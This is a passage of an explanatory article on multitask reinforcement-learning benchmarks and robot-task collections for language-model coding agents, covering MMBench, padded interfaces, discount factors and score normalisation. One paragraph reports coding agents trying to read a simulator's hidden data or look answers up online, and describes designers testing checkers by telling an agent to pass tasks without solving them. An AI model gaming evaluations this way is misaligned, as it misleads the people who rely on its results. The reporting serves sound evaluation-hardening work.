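New tasks can fill gaps that the old ones leave. MiniArcade has 22 tasks in 14 small games, and 19 of the tasks are in the training set. Every task can provide either images or a short list of numbers, such as the positions of objects. The Atari emulator does not offer such a list. Hansen and colleagues designed both MiniArcade and Newt, so Newt's large lead there over the other reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison is weaker evidence than it would be if somebody else had made the games. However, there is no sign that they tailored the games to Newt, and Newt also did well in domains that other people built.

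A broad collection also takes a lot of work and computing to run. MMBench's tasks need several robot simulators, two-dimensional game engines and an Atari emulator, which run at different speeds and depend on different software. Hansen and colleagues supply a ready-made Docker image and software that lets the environments run side by side without waiting for one another. With these, training Newt on all 200 tasks takes about 11 days on a single RTX 3090, an older consumer graphics card, or 4.6 days on two newer RTX 5090s. Training the specialists that recorded the demonstrations took far more computing, an estimated 1,300 hours on an RTX 5090. *RoboVerse* (2025) describes another way to reduce the work, a single platform that supports several simulators and many robot bodies.

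With a fixed budget of training steps, adding tasks also reduces the practice an agent gets on each one. Newt's 100 million steps come to 500,000 per task, a tenth of what most of the specialists received. With only 50 tasks, Newt could have had 2 million steps on each. A low score on a large collection can therefore mean that the tasks interfere with one another or that the agent needed more practice.

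### MMBench2 and unequal amounts of data

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) extends MMBench into MMBench2, which is mainly a dataset for training world models that predict video. It contains 65,600 recorded episodes, or 427 hours of video, with the action and reward at every step. The quality of play varies, and some recordings show people playing freely. This variety is useful because a world model also has to predict what happens when an agent makes a mistake, and expert demonstrations contain few mistakes.

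The dataset covers the 200 training tasks of MMBench and ten new tasks that Hansen and Wang kept out of training. It comes with the simulators, so researchers can check a predicted video against what happens in simulation and collect more data where the predictions are poor.

Each of the 200 training tasks contributes 260 episodes, but episodes last from 25 to 1,000 steps, so some tasks supply far more of the frames used to train the world model than others. The 20 tasks with the most video, mainly Atari games, supply 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least supply only 0.7%. If the episodes are as long as in MMBench, the 27 Atari games provide about 35% of the frames, while Meta-World, the largest domain with 49 tasks, provides only about 6%.

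Hansen and Wang argue that such gaps cause a world model to "hallucinate", or predict a realistic video of something that would not happen. In one example, the model was given a maze it had never seen, and it put the agent and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from its training data. Hansen and Wang found that such errors were concentrated in situations with little data. They then changed the training so that the model saw each task equally often, regardless of how many frames the task had. This reduced all three of their measures of hallucination without requiring extra resources. Designers who can't add tasks can therefore still partly correct an imbalance by changing how they sample the data.

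### Robot collections for language models

In the autumn of 2026, researchers began to publish large collections of robot tasks for a different kind of agent, the coding agent, which is a general-purpose language model that can write and run programs. Interest grew quickly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results after five attempts.

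Three of the new collections differ widely in their tasks and robot bodies. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to be broad and to include many bodies. *RoboUniverse-10K* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a very large number of tasks for just two robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim, a small test with ten tasks for one humanoid.

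| Collection | Tasks | Robot bodies | Best model tested | Its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied First Exam | 1,156, of which 456 form the core test | 47 | GPT-6 Astra | 34% of core tasks with realistic sensing |
| RoboUniverse-10K | 10,307 for training and 500 for testing | 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 86% of test tasks |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | 10 | 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71 out of 100, with partial credit |

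**Embodied First Exam** combines 26 existing suites with nine new ones. Of the 745 tasks in the existing suites, 618 use one arm, two arms or an arm on a moving base. Wang and colleagues built the new suites because the existing ones had few tasks for other bodies and skills. In the new suites, humanoids play football, robot hands open jars, and arms untie knots or catch balls. One suite mixes harmless requests with dangerous ones that the agent should refuse.

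Wang and colleagues then reduced the collection to a core set of 456 harder tasks by removing those they judged easy and those that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved. They kept any task that a suite's creators asked to keep. DeepMind's designers had used nearly the opposite rule for the Control Suite's benchmark set, which includes only tasks that at least one agent could solve. About 62% of the new tasks remained, compared with 27% of the older ones. Only two of the 50 tasks in MetaWorld+, a newer version of Meta-World, are in the core set. GPT-6 Astra's 34% is its score on this harder set, so its success rate on all 1,156 tasks would probably be much higher. Wang and colleagues also note that using GPT-6 Luna as the filter may have removed tasks that suit related models, including GPT-6 Astra.

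BEHAVIOR-1K contributes the most tasks to the core set, with 71. Its designers chose household activities using surveys of where people most want help from robots, according to The Decoder's *BEHAVIOR-1K is set to become for robotics what ImageNet was*. This method, which few others have tried, ties the tasks more clearly to practical use than choosing whatever existing simulators can do, though many of the activities are long and difficult to simulate.

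**RoboUniverse-10K** avoids most of the manual work of building tasks. Liu and colleagues started with videos of real robots. From each one, a coding agent rebuilt the scene in a simulator and wrote an instruction and a program to check for success. A second agent looked for errors, such as objects passing through each other or a checking program that accepted a failed attempt. To avoid inflating the total, Liu and colleagues did not count a video as a new task if only the camera angle, surface appearance or starting positions had changed.

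The collection has about 50 times as many training tasks as MMBench, but they all run in one simulator and use either a single Franka arm or a pair of AgileX arms. The 500 test tasks are new, but they came from the same process and use the same robots. This makes them a good test of how an agent handles new objects and goals, but not new robot bodies.

The results on these tasks fell into two groups. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 85.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 76.8%, followed by two other OpenAI models at around 50%. The remaining seven models solved 10% or less. The groups differed mainly in grasping. The weaker models succeeded in 32% of the tasks that only required toppling or pressing something, but in no more than 4% of those that required a grasp. Cloth tasks were difficult for all the models, and the four best solved only 36% of them on average.

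AA-Robotics-Sim has only ten tasks, so each makes up a tenth of the final score. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package, and most could usually play a melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model put any laundry in the washing machine. Replacing the laundry task with another musical instrument could noticeably raise every model's score.

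### How these tests differ from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's weights, but the language model's weights stay fixed in all three of these tests. The model receives an instruction, camera images and joint positions, and uses knowledge from its earlier training to decide what to do. A model in RoboUniverse-10K's test also gets much less experience of a task, with one attempt of typically no more than 3,000 steps, while Newt takes 500,000 steps per task in MMBench. The model's result is therefore little evidence of how well a learning algorithm works.

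AA-Robotics-Sim comes somewhat closer to measuring learning. Artificial Analysis gives each model five practice episodes per task and lets it keep any notes and programs it writes. It then tests the model in ten new scenes, and the model starts each one with a copy of those files. The files store what the model learns from practice as text and code that a person can read.

Reinforcement learning usually depends on being able to restart a task. A simulated walker that falls over, for example, returns to its starting position and tries again. Embodied First Exam's "Standard" setting usually allows no restarts, because a real robot can't undo a dropped glass. Its "Privileged" setting allows unlimited restarts and reveals the exact state of the simulation. On the 391 core tasks that have both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% in the Privileged setting and 30% in the Standard setting.

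To investigate the difference, Wang and colleagues added the privileges to the Standard setting one at a time. GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of the tasks in the Standard setting, 45% when given the exact position of every object, 53% with unlimited restarts, and 68% with both. Unlimited restarts helped this model more than exact positions did. A language model's benchmark score is hard to interpret without the rules on restarts.

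Most simulators wait for the agent to choose an action. This makes little difference to a small trained network, which can respond in milliseconds, but a language model may need much longer. Wang and colleagues therefore let the simulation keep running in a third setting, for tasks in which timing matters. On 54 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 23 to 17 and those of Claude Opus 5.5 from 10 to 4. The models adapted by writing a program to control the robot in 97% of the sampled attempts in this setting. When the simulation waited, they more often chose each movement themselves.

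A coding agent can also use reinforcement learning as a tool. In one football task, where each agent had to control two humanoids joint by joint, Wang and colleagues gave some agents a graphics processor, a reinforcement-learning library and an example of training. In the two settings without privileges, 17 of 20 attempts with this equipment trained a policy, and four won the match. None of the 20 attempts without it won. The equipped version differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Agents trained a policy in only six of the 1,489 attempts that Wang and colleagues sampled across the exam.

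Designers have to control what coding agents can reach, because these agents can run any program. A trained policy receives only the observations the designer sends it, but a coding agent might search for the answer online or try to read the simulator's hidden data. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the weaker models attempted something like this in 11.4% of their episodes, and the stronger models in 0.1%. None obtained hidden information, because the simulator and the checking program ran separately from the agent. Wang and colleagues used a similar separation. Before adding a suite, they also told an agent to pass its tasks without solving them, and fixed the checking program if the agent succeeded.

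The software around the model, called a harness, also affects the results. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the core tasks in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. This 12-point gap is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 when each used its own company's harness. Wang and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

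Direct comparisons between language models and trained policies, such as those in the simulated robot-control test RoboColiseum, are more informative about which approach works better for a given task. According to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, four leading language models scored much higher than specialised robot policies on instruction following and spatial understanding. However, all four scored below a specialised policy called Paimon on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. Which approach scores higher overall therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the designers include.

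## Giving different tasks one interface

A coding agent can read about a new robot and write a program to suit it, but a trained policy is limited to the number of inputs and outputs its designers chose before training. A network built for the walker takes in 24 numbers and puts out 6, so it can't accept the 8 numbers that describe a lunar lander or send commands to the lander's 2 thrusters. Language-model agents have a milder version of this problem, because researchers have to write new software to connect them to each benchmark. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard for these connections.

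Hansen and colleagues gave all 200 MMBench tasks the same interface, which consists of fixed-length lists of numbers, masks that mark the unused entries, and a written instruction. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) later used the same interface for a different agent.

### A walker and a lunar lander in the same network

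The table shows what happens to two tasks with very different bodies.

| | Walker, run | Lunar lander, land |
|---|---|---|
| State from the simulator | 24 numbers | 8 numbers |
| Zeros added to reach 128 | 104 | 120 |
| Description of the body | "2D walker with 6 controllable joints across 2 legs" | "2D lunar lander with 2 controllable thrusters" |
| Instruction | "Run forward as fast as possible" | "Land safely on the landing pad" |
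| Numbers that represent the text | 512 | 512 |
| Total input to the network | 640 numbers | 640 numbers |
| Action entries used | 6 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

Each time Newt chooses an action, it goes through the same steps for both tasks:

1. The software adds zeros to the end of the state until it has 128 entries. This step is called padding. The longest state in the benchmark, the memory of the Atari console, has exactly 128.
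2. CLIP, a network trained earlier on images and their captions, turns the text into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. CLIP's weights stay fixed and each task has only one text, so the software can store the embedding and reuse it.
3. The encoder, the first part of Newt's own network, takes in the state and the embedding and compresses these 640 numbers into 512.
4. The policy takes in this summary, along with the text embedding again, and suggests an action with 16 entries.
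5. Newt's planner samples 512 possible sequences of three actions, including some from the policy, and uses the world model to predict how well each would turn out. It then samples new sequences closer to the best 64. After six rounds, it picks one sequence and passes its first action to the simulator, which uses 6 entries for the walker and 2 for the lander.

Padding makes the lists the same length, but their entries still have different meanings. The first action entry drives a joint of the walker and a thruster of the lander, so an agent can't directly reuse what it learns about an entry in one task when it moves to the other. It can in Meta-World, where each of the four action entries controls the gripper in the same way in every task, as *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) describes.

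The network's first layer applies the same weights to a given entry in every task. The text embedding helps separate the entry's meanings by affecting which of that layer's units become active, so later layers can treat the same number differently for a walker and a lander. But the network has to learn this separation from experience.

To test how much the encoder contributes, Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed it from their agent, MR.Q, so that the policy received the state and the text embedding directly. After 10 million training steps, this simpler agent did at least as well as Newt in four of MMBench's domains. The full MR.Q, whose encoder also learns to predict what will happen next, did better than the simpler agent in three of those domains and about as well in the fourth.

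The encoder also produced a richer internal description of the tasks. In DMControl Extended, it took 89 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in MR.Q's internal features, compared with 21 for the agent without an encoder. In MuJoCo, the figures were 66 and 15. Joining the state and text into one list is therefore a workable interface, but what the network learns to do with that list can matter considerably.

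The fixed lengths also limit which bodies can be included. No training domain in MMBench uses more than 12 action entries, so the fixed length of 16 leaves some room for larger bodies. But the DeepMind Control Suite's humanoid needs 21, and adding it would require a wider network and new training.

### Why unused actions need a mask

Unused entries in the state do little harm, because a zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. Unused actions cause more trouble because the network produces a number for every entry, including the 14 that do nothing in the lander task. MMBench therefore supplies a mask for each task, a list that marks which entries the task uses.

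*TD-MPC2* (2023), which introduced Newt's predecessor, gives two reasons for masking the policy's output. First, meaningless entries could affect the agent's value estimates. The value network takes in the whole action, so random numbers in the lander's unused entries could change its estimate even though they don't affect the lander.

The second reason for the mask is exploration. Training gives the policy a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, so that it keeps trying alternatives. Without a mask, the policy could earn this bonus by varying the lander's 14 unused entries while always firing the thrusters in the same way. The mask excludes those entries from the bonus.

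Masks also matter when an agent learns by copying demonstrations. Suppose its actions differ from the demonstrated ones by 0.4 in every real entry, a squared error of 0.16, and match them in the unused entries. Averaged over all 16 entries, the error would be 0.06 for the walker but only 0.02 for the lander, so training would put less weight on the lander's mistakes because it has fewer controls. With a mask, the average covers only the real entries and is 0.16 for both. Hansen and colleagues used masks in their copying agent so that actions of different lengths would count equally.

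### Adding images

Every task in MMBench can also provide a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, either with the list of numbers or instead of it. Some simulators can produce this size directly, but the software resizes Box2D's images and adds a border to Atari's smaller screen.

When Newt uses images, a pretrained network called DINOv2 turns each one into 768 numbers. These join the state and the text embedding, which increases the input from 640 to 1,408 numbers. Newt receives only one image at a time, which doesn't directly show how fast anything is moving, but the state often includes this information.

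Hansen and colleagues added images to a trained Newt agent and continued training it for 30 million steps. The overall score barely changed, from 0.438 to 0.442, but scores in some domains changed more. They rose by 0.125 in RoboDesk and 0.069 in Meta-World, where the agent handles objects, and fell by 0.029 in DMControl. Images may well help with handling objects, though some of the gain could have come from the additional training.

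### Telling the agent which task to do

The walker's state is the same whether its task is to stand, walk or run. An agent that receives only this state can't tell from the first observation which behavior will earn a reward. Designers can deal with this in several ways.

The simplest interface gives the agent only its observations. An agent can usually tell which Atari game it is playing from the screen, but it can't tell RoboDesk's tasks apart this way because they all look the same. An agent with a memory could try different actions and infer the task from the rewards, but this would take up part of each episode.

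Another option is to number the tasks and give the agent a task index. For 200 tasks, this is usually a list of 200 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 whose position identifies the task. This is easy to build, but it contains no information about what the tasks have in common, so the lists for "run forward" and "run backward" are as different from each other as either is from the list for bowling.

TD-MPC2 gives each task a learned embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. One released version has 96 numbers per task, according to *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026). Similar tasks can end up with similar embeddings, so the network can learn how tasks are related. The agent still uses the task's index to look up its embedding, so Hansen and colleagues describe this method as using task indices.

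Neither an index nor a learned embedding can describe a new task. If a researcher adds task 201, it has no position in the old list, and any new embedding starts untrained. The researcher could reuse an old task's embedding, but would have to know which one. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) investigates a related idea, in which an agent trained on 70 tasks starts learning ten new ones from retrieved representations.

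A written instruction avoids this problem because CLIP can embed any sentence, including one the agent never saw in training. MMBench's texts describe both the body and the goal, and both are necessary. The walker and the half-cheetah, for example, have the same instruction to run forward as fast as possible, and only the description of the body distinguishes them.

Hansen and colleagues trained Newt on all 200 tasks with and without the instructions. The instructions raised the average score by about 18%, from 0.371 to 0.438. The improvement was largest in domains such as RoboDesk, where the agent can't identify the task from its observations.

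The agent without instructions still reached 85% of the full score, probably because the state often gives clues about the task. Even the number of zeros at the end of the state can help distinguish a lander from a robot arm.

The experiment shows that telling the agent which task it faces helps, but it doesn't show that the agent understands language. Newt did about as well on the training tasks with task indices as with instructions. Each task has only one fixed sentence, so the network could learn to use the sentence's embedding as an arbitrary label, like an index. Language should therefore help mainly on new tasks, although unfamiliar wording can make Newt fail there.

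### A discount factor for each task

Tasks with a common input format can still need very different amounts of foresight. The shortest episodes in MMBench last 25 steps and the longest 1,000, so a single discount factor γ would suit some tasks badly. A reward 200 steps away would count for less than 0.01% of an immediate one with γ = 0.95, but about 13% with γ = 0.99.

Some domains have a customary discount factor. For tasks without one, Hansen and colleagues calculate it from the episode length T, as in TD-MPC2:

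γ = (T/5 − 1) / (T/5), limited to the range from 0.95 to 0.995.

The formula before the limits is the same as 1 − 5/T, so longer episodes get a higher discount factor.

| Episode length, T | T/5 | Result before limits | Discount factor used | A reward loses half its weight after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.95 | 14 steps |
| 500 steps | 100 | 99/100 = 0.99 | 0.99 | 69 steps |
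| 1,000 steps | 200 | 199/200 = 0.995 | 0.995 | 138 steps |

The lower limit matters a lot for the shortest tasks. With a discount factor of 0.80, a reward on the last of 25 steps would count for only about 0.5% as much as a reward on the first. With 0.95, it counts for about 29% as much, so success at the end can still affect what the agent learns. The upper limit has no effect in MMBench because the longest episodes give a discount factor of exactly 0.995.

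T is the number of choices the agent makes in an episode, which may differ from the number of simulator steps. In the DeepMind Control Suite, Newt holds each action for two simulator steps, so T is 500 for an episode of 1,000 simulator steps. The rule therefore gives the walker a discount factor of 0.99.

Different discount factors also put value estimates on different scales. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, the value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 with γ = 0.95 and 200 with γ = 0.995. Newt handles this by predicting probabilities for 101 ranges of values on a logarithmic scale, so the same part of the network can represent both small and large values.

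Setting a discount factor for each task gives the agent some information about that task, but much less than tuning would. The rule needs only the episode length, so researchers can apply it to a new task without trying several settings. Hansen and colleagues also added per-task discount factors and written instructions to PPO and FastTD3, two of the algorithms they compared with Newt. Without these additions, part of Newt's lead could have come from better information about the tasks.

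### What changes in the original tasks

Padding and masks leave a task's physics and goal unchanged, but Hansen and colleagues also made changes that affect what an agent must do to score well.

| Source | Usual version | MMBench version |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo and Box2D | A fall or crash can end the episode | Every episode runs for a fixed number of steps |
| Atari, length | A game can last more than 100,000 steps | Episodes last 1,000 steps |
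| Atari, observation | Usually the screen | 128 bytes of game memory, with images as an option |
| Atari, actions | Up to 18 joystick and button combinations | Three continuous numbers |
| OGBench | Learning from recorded data, with no detailed reward for some tasks | Learning by acting, with new rewards and the goal's position in the observation |

**Early endings.** Hansen and colleagues changed the tasks so that a fall no longer ends the episode, to match the other domains. The agent may be able to get up and earn more reward, so a fall loses it less reward in some tasks, but it also has to act from positions it would never have encountered in the original. The change also simplifies learning, because the agent can calculate value the same way at every step without predicting whether the task is about to end.

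MMBench limits Atari games to 1,000 steps, which makes it practical to train on them alongside short robot tasks but puts less weight on survival and more on scoring quickly than the full game does. An agent that scores 10 points every 1,000 steps and survives for 20,000 steps would get 200 points in the full game but only 10 in MMBench. Another agent that scores 15 points in the first 1,000 steps and then loses would do worse than the first in the full game but better in MMBench.

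Most published Atari results come from agents that learn from the screen. An agent can instead read the console's memory, which removes the need to recognise objects in an image, but it then has to work out what each byte means in each game. Hansen and colleagues call this solution "admittedly not ideal", although they checked that agents trained on single games could learn from the memory.

**Continuous joystick actions**

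Newt's planner looks for good actions by sampling numbers and gradually adjusting their average and spread. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) explains that this method suits continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, but not a choice from a fixed list. Options such as "up" and "fire" have no useful average.

MMBench therefore uses the Continuous Arcade Learning Environment (*CALE*; Farebrother and Castro, 2024), which is built on the same Atari emulator. The agent chooses three numbers that determine how far and in what direction to push the joystick, and whether to press the fire button. If the push is below a threshold, the joystick stays in the centre. Otherwise, the software selects the nearest of eight directions. The software also uses a threshold to determine whether to press the button. The nine joystick positions, with or without the button, give the original 18 combinations.

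This conversion makes the actions continuous for the agent, but the game still receives one of 18 commands. Each direction covers 45 degrees, so a change of 40 degrees may have no effect, while a change of 1 degree can turn "right" into "up and right". The agent also has to deal with all 18 commands in every game, including those the discrete version can leave out, which may make learning harder. Discrete actions remain the default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Interface*.

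*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) keeps the usual Atari actions by training one agent on 26 Atari games and a separate one on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, but neither agent has to learn both games and robot control.

Hansen and colleagues wrote new rewards for OGBench tasks that give the agent feedback as it works toward the goal. They still judge most of these tasks by whether the agent reaches the goal, but the original tasks did not provide this feedback. The agent can now also gather its own experience.

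These changes make it hard to interpret a gap between an MMBench score and a published one. If Newt scored lower on an Atari game than DQN did in 2015, the cause could be a weaker algorithm, the shorter game, the use of memory or the continuous actions. Rescaling the scores would not fix this, because it can't show how the agent would have played the rest of the game or played with the original controls.

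The problem is smaller in the DeepMind Control Suite. Its tasks already had a fixed length, researchers commonly hold each action for two steps, and returns still range from 0 to 1,000. Even there, researchers comparing agents have to account for how much training each one received and whether it learned one task or 200.

The reliable way to compare an older algorithm with Newt is to retrain it on MMBench's versions of the tasks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues used 10 million training steps for most of their experiments, and ran both Newt and MR.Q for that long. Newt's published score was measured after 100 million steps, so using it would have given Newt ten times as much experience as MR.Q.

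### Alternatives to padding

Designers can also turn every input into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, accepts sequences of different lengths. If each state and action number became one token, the lander would need 10 tokens per step, the walker 30 and an Atari game 131. A humanoid with 21 joints would need more tokens, but the network would not have to be redesigned. Text and image patches could go into the same sequence, so the network could relate individual words to individual objects.

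The main disadvantage is the amount of computing. A standard Transformer compares every token with every other one, so 131 tokens require about 170 times as many comparisons as 10. The computing needed for each prediction also matters because Newt's planner makes so many. It tests 512 sequences of three actions in each of six rounds, or about 9,200 predicted steps, before it carries out one action. A small network that processes a fixed list is well suited to making that many predictions.

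Designers can also combine the two approaches. The world model that Hansen and Wang trained on MMBench2 uses a Transformer and represents each video frame with 32 tokens, but it pads each action to 16 numbers and turns the result into a single token. This keeps the sequence short, but an action still can't have more than 16 numbers.

A third possibility is to give each body its own input and output layers and share only the middle of the network. The walker's layers would take in 24 numbers and put out 6, while the lander's would take in 8 and put out 2. This removes the need for padding and masks, and the network no longer has to use the same first-layer weights for a joint angle and a byte of game memory. The additional layers can be small. With 1,024 units, the walker's input layer would need about 25,000 weights for its state, compared with 20 million in all of Newt.

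The drawback of separate layers is that a new body needs new input and output layers, which start untrained. The middle of the network may contain useful knowledge, but the agent can't use it properly until it has trained those layers. Separate layers are therefore a good choice when the bodies are known in advance or the agent can practise with each new one. With padding, an agent can at least attempt a new task immediately if the body's inputs and outputs fit within the padded size, although the entries may have unfamiliar meanings. Some networks instead take a description of the body as input and use it to work out what each sensor and joint does.

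Hansen and colleagues tested the effects of model size, instructions, demonstrations and planning, but did not compare padding with alternatives such as separate layers. Their results show that padding works well enough to train one agent on 200 tasks, but not how much of Newt's weakness in domains such as Atari comes from the interface. Training otherwise identical agents with padded lists and with separate layers would help answer this, especially with the same tasks and training budget.

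## Putting different scores on one scale

Researchers can't compare two agents by simply averaging their returns, even if they train both on the same tasks. Say one agent averages 0 in Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, and gets 900 out of 1,000 for running with the walker. A second agent averages 20 in Pong and gets 850 with the walker. The first agent has the higher average, 450 against 435, although it is only slightly better at running and far worse at Pong. The units are also arbitrary. If Pong awarded 100 points per rally instead of one, the second agent would have the higher average, 1,425 against 450.

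Researchers therefore normalise scores before averaging them, usually with a formula of this form:

normalised score = (score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

On the shared scale, a low reference score becomes 0 and a high reference score becomes 1. The common methods differ in where these two references come from.

| Method | Low reference | High reference | Meaning of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
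| Human-normalised score | Random play | A human player's score | As good as that player |
| Fixed maximum | 0 | The highest possible return, such as 1,000 | Full reward at every step |
| Success rate | No successes | Success in every attempt | The agent never fails |
| Score relative to a specialist | Random play | A specialist's score | As good as that specialist |

**Human-normalised scores** are the usual choice for Atari. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, use this version:

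(agent − random) / |human − random|

If random play earns 200 points, the human 1,000 and the agent 600, the agent's normalised score is 0.5. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, describe dividing by the human score alone, which would give 0.6 for the same game. Scores also depend on the time limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues let their agents play for up to 30 minutes, while the original DQN evaluation allowed five, and a good player can collect many more points in the extra time.

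Human-normalised scores also have no upper limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that two agents scored above 50 in the game James Bond. A score of 50 in one game adds about 0.9 to an average over 55 games, nearly as much as human-level play in all of them.

**Dividing by a fixed maximum** is simple when every task has one, as in the DeepMind Control Suite. But full reward at every step may be physically impossible. The suite's simulated cheetah earns full reward only once it reaches 10 metres per second, which takes time, so even a perfect policy would score below 1.0. A score of 0.8 could be close to the best possible result on one task and mediocre on another.

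**Success rates** are easy to understand, but they don't measure partial progress or speed. In Meta-World, a robot that pushes a puck to just outside the goal gets the same 0 as one that never touches it, and success after 20 steps counts the same as success after 90.

**Scores relative to a specialist** compare an agent's result with one known to be achievable, but they depend on how good the specialist is. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method for offline learning. Its "expert" is the player, human or not, that produced the dataset, so a score of 1.0 can mean matching a poor player. If the expert is barely better than random, the denominator, which is the gap between their scores, is close to zero and the result is meaningless. Omi and colleagues left datasets with almost no reward out of their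 analyses.

### What 1.0 means in MMBench

MMBench combines two of these methods, and some domains use both:

| Scoring | Domains | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Meta-World, RoboDesk and all but one OGBench task | 66 |
| Success rate where the task has a clear criterion, otherwise rescaled return | ManiSkill3, MiniArcade | 55 |
| Rescaled return | DMControl, DMControl Extended, MuJoCo, Box2D, Atari and one OGBench task | 79 |

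A score of 0.5 therefore means different things in different benchmarks. In Meta-World, it means the agent succeeded in half its attempts. In DMControl, it could mean the walker moved at a moderate speed in every attempt and never fell.

Hansen and colleagues note that for tasks scored by return, 1.0 is only an upper bound, which an agent may be unable to reach. This matters most in Atari, where games have no natural maximum. The researchers chose a separate rescaling for each game, taking the limit of 1,000 steps into account. Single-task specialists averaged only 0.51 on Atari, so Newt's score of 0.13 is closer to a good result than the scale suggests, but it is still only about a quarter of the specialists' score.

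### Unequal rewards during training

Normalising scores for a results table doesn't change what the agent learned. The agent may still have received rewards of very different sizes during training, which needs a separate fix.

Many agents train their value function by reducing the squared difference between its estimate v and the observed return G. This changes the weights in proportion to G − v. If the estimate is off by 0.5 in Pong and by 500 in Ms. Pac-Man, the Ms. Pac-Man error changes the weights about 1,000 times as much, other things being equal. The effect is even stronger in the network's earlier layers, where van Hasselt and colleagues showed that doubling the returns can quadruple the changes. Large changes can damage what the network has already learned. A smaller learning rate would prevent this, but then the agent would learn almost nothing from Pong.

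DQN's reward clipping changes the agent's goal to collecting many rewards rather than large ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent gets the same reward for eating a ghost worth up to 1,600 points as for eating a far less valuable pellet. Clipping also doesn't correct for how often games give rewards. Hessel and colleagues point out that a game that gives a reward every second still produces larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute.

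**PopArt** rescales the returns instead. It keeps running estimates of their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and trains the network to predict a normalised return. For each new return G:

1. Update the running averages of the returns and their squares: μ ← (1 − β)μ + βG and ν ← (1 − β)ν + βG², where β is a small number such as 0.0003.
2. Calculate the standard deviation, σ = √(ν − μ²).
3. Adjust the network's last layer so that the change in μ and σ doesn't alter its value estimates.
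4. Train the network to predict (G − μ)/σ.

The adjustment in step 3 is important. Suppose μ is 100, σ is 20 and the network's output is 0.5. Its value estimate is 20 × 0.5 + 100 = 110. Some very large returns then raise μ to 150 and σ to 50. Without an adjustment, the same output would now mean 50 × 0.5 + 150 = 175, although the agent has learned nothing new about this situation. PopArt prevents this by changing the last layer's weights w and constant term b:

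w′ = (σ/σ′)w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

The output becomes −0.8, and the estimate is still 50 × (−0.8) + 150 = 110.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt by training separate agents on 57 Atari games. Without clipping or PopArt, the typical size of the learning signal varied between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced this to a factor of almost 10,000, and PopArt to less than 100. PopArt also changed how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts, but in Time Pilot, it went after a valuable mothership and scored fewer points than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in normalised score was only 0.4 percentage points, while the mean difference was 34, because scores rose enormously in a few games.

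Hessel and colleagues trained a single agent on 57 games and gave each game its own μ and σ. The value of μ rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. When trained on unclipped rewards, the agent reached a median human-normalised score of 107.0% with PopArt and 0.3% without it. Both figures use the same reporting formula, so the difference came from training. PopArt also requires a separate value output for each game, which could have helped by itself, so Hessel and colleagues trained an agent with separate outputs but no rescaling. It did slightly worse than the ordinary agent.

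Newt **predicts values as categories**, giving a probability to each of 101 ranges of values. A cross-entropy loss compares these probabilities with the target. For each range, the learning signal is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so it always lies between −1 and 1, however large the return. With squared error, the signal has no such limit.

The ranges follow a logarithmic scale, so they are wider for large values, and the estimates there are less precise. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes the function sign(x) · (√(|x| + 1) − 1), which compresses large values less than Dreamer's symlog does and turns 1,000 into about 31.

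Nauman and colleagues compared ways of training one agent on nine humanoid tasks. With plain squared error, the strength of the learning signal differed greatly between tasks. Dividing each task's rewards by the highest return achieved so far helped somewhat, and combining this with categorical prediction worked best. However, about 60% of the total improvement in their experiments came from giving the value network a better design and many more weights, not from categorical prediction.

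### Four ways to summarise a set of scores

Once the scores are on one scale, researchers still have to choose how to combine them. In this invented example, three agents each have one score on eight tasks:

| Agent | Scores on the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 9.0 |
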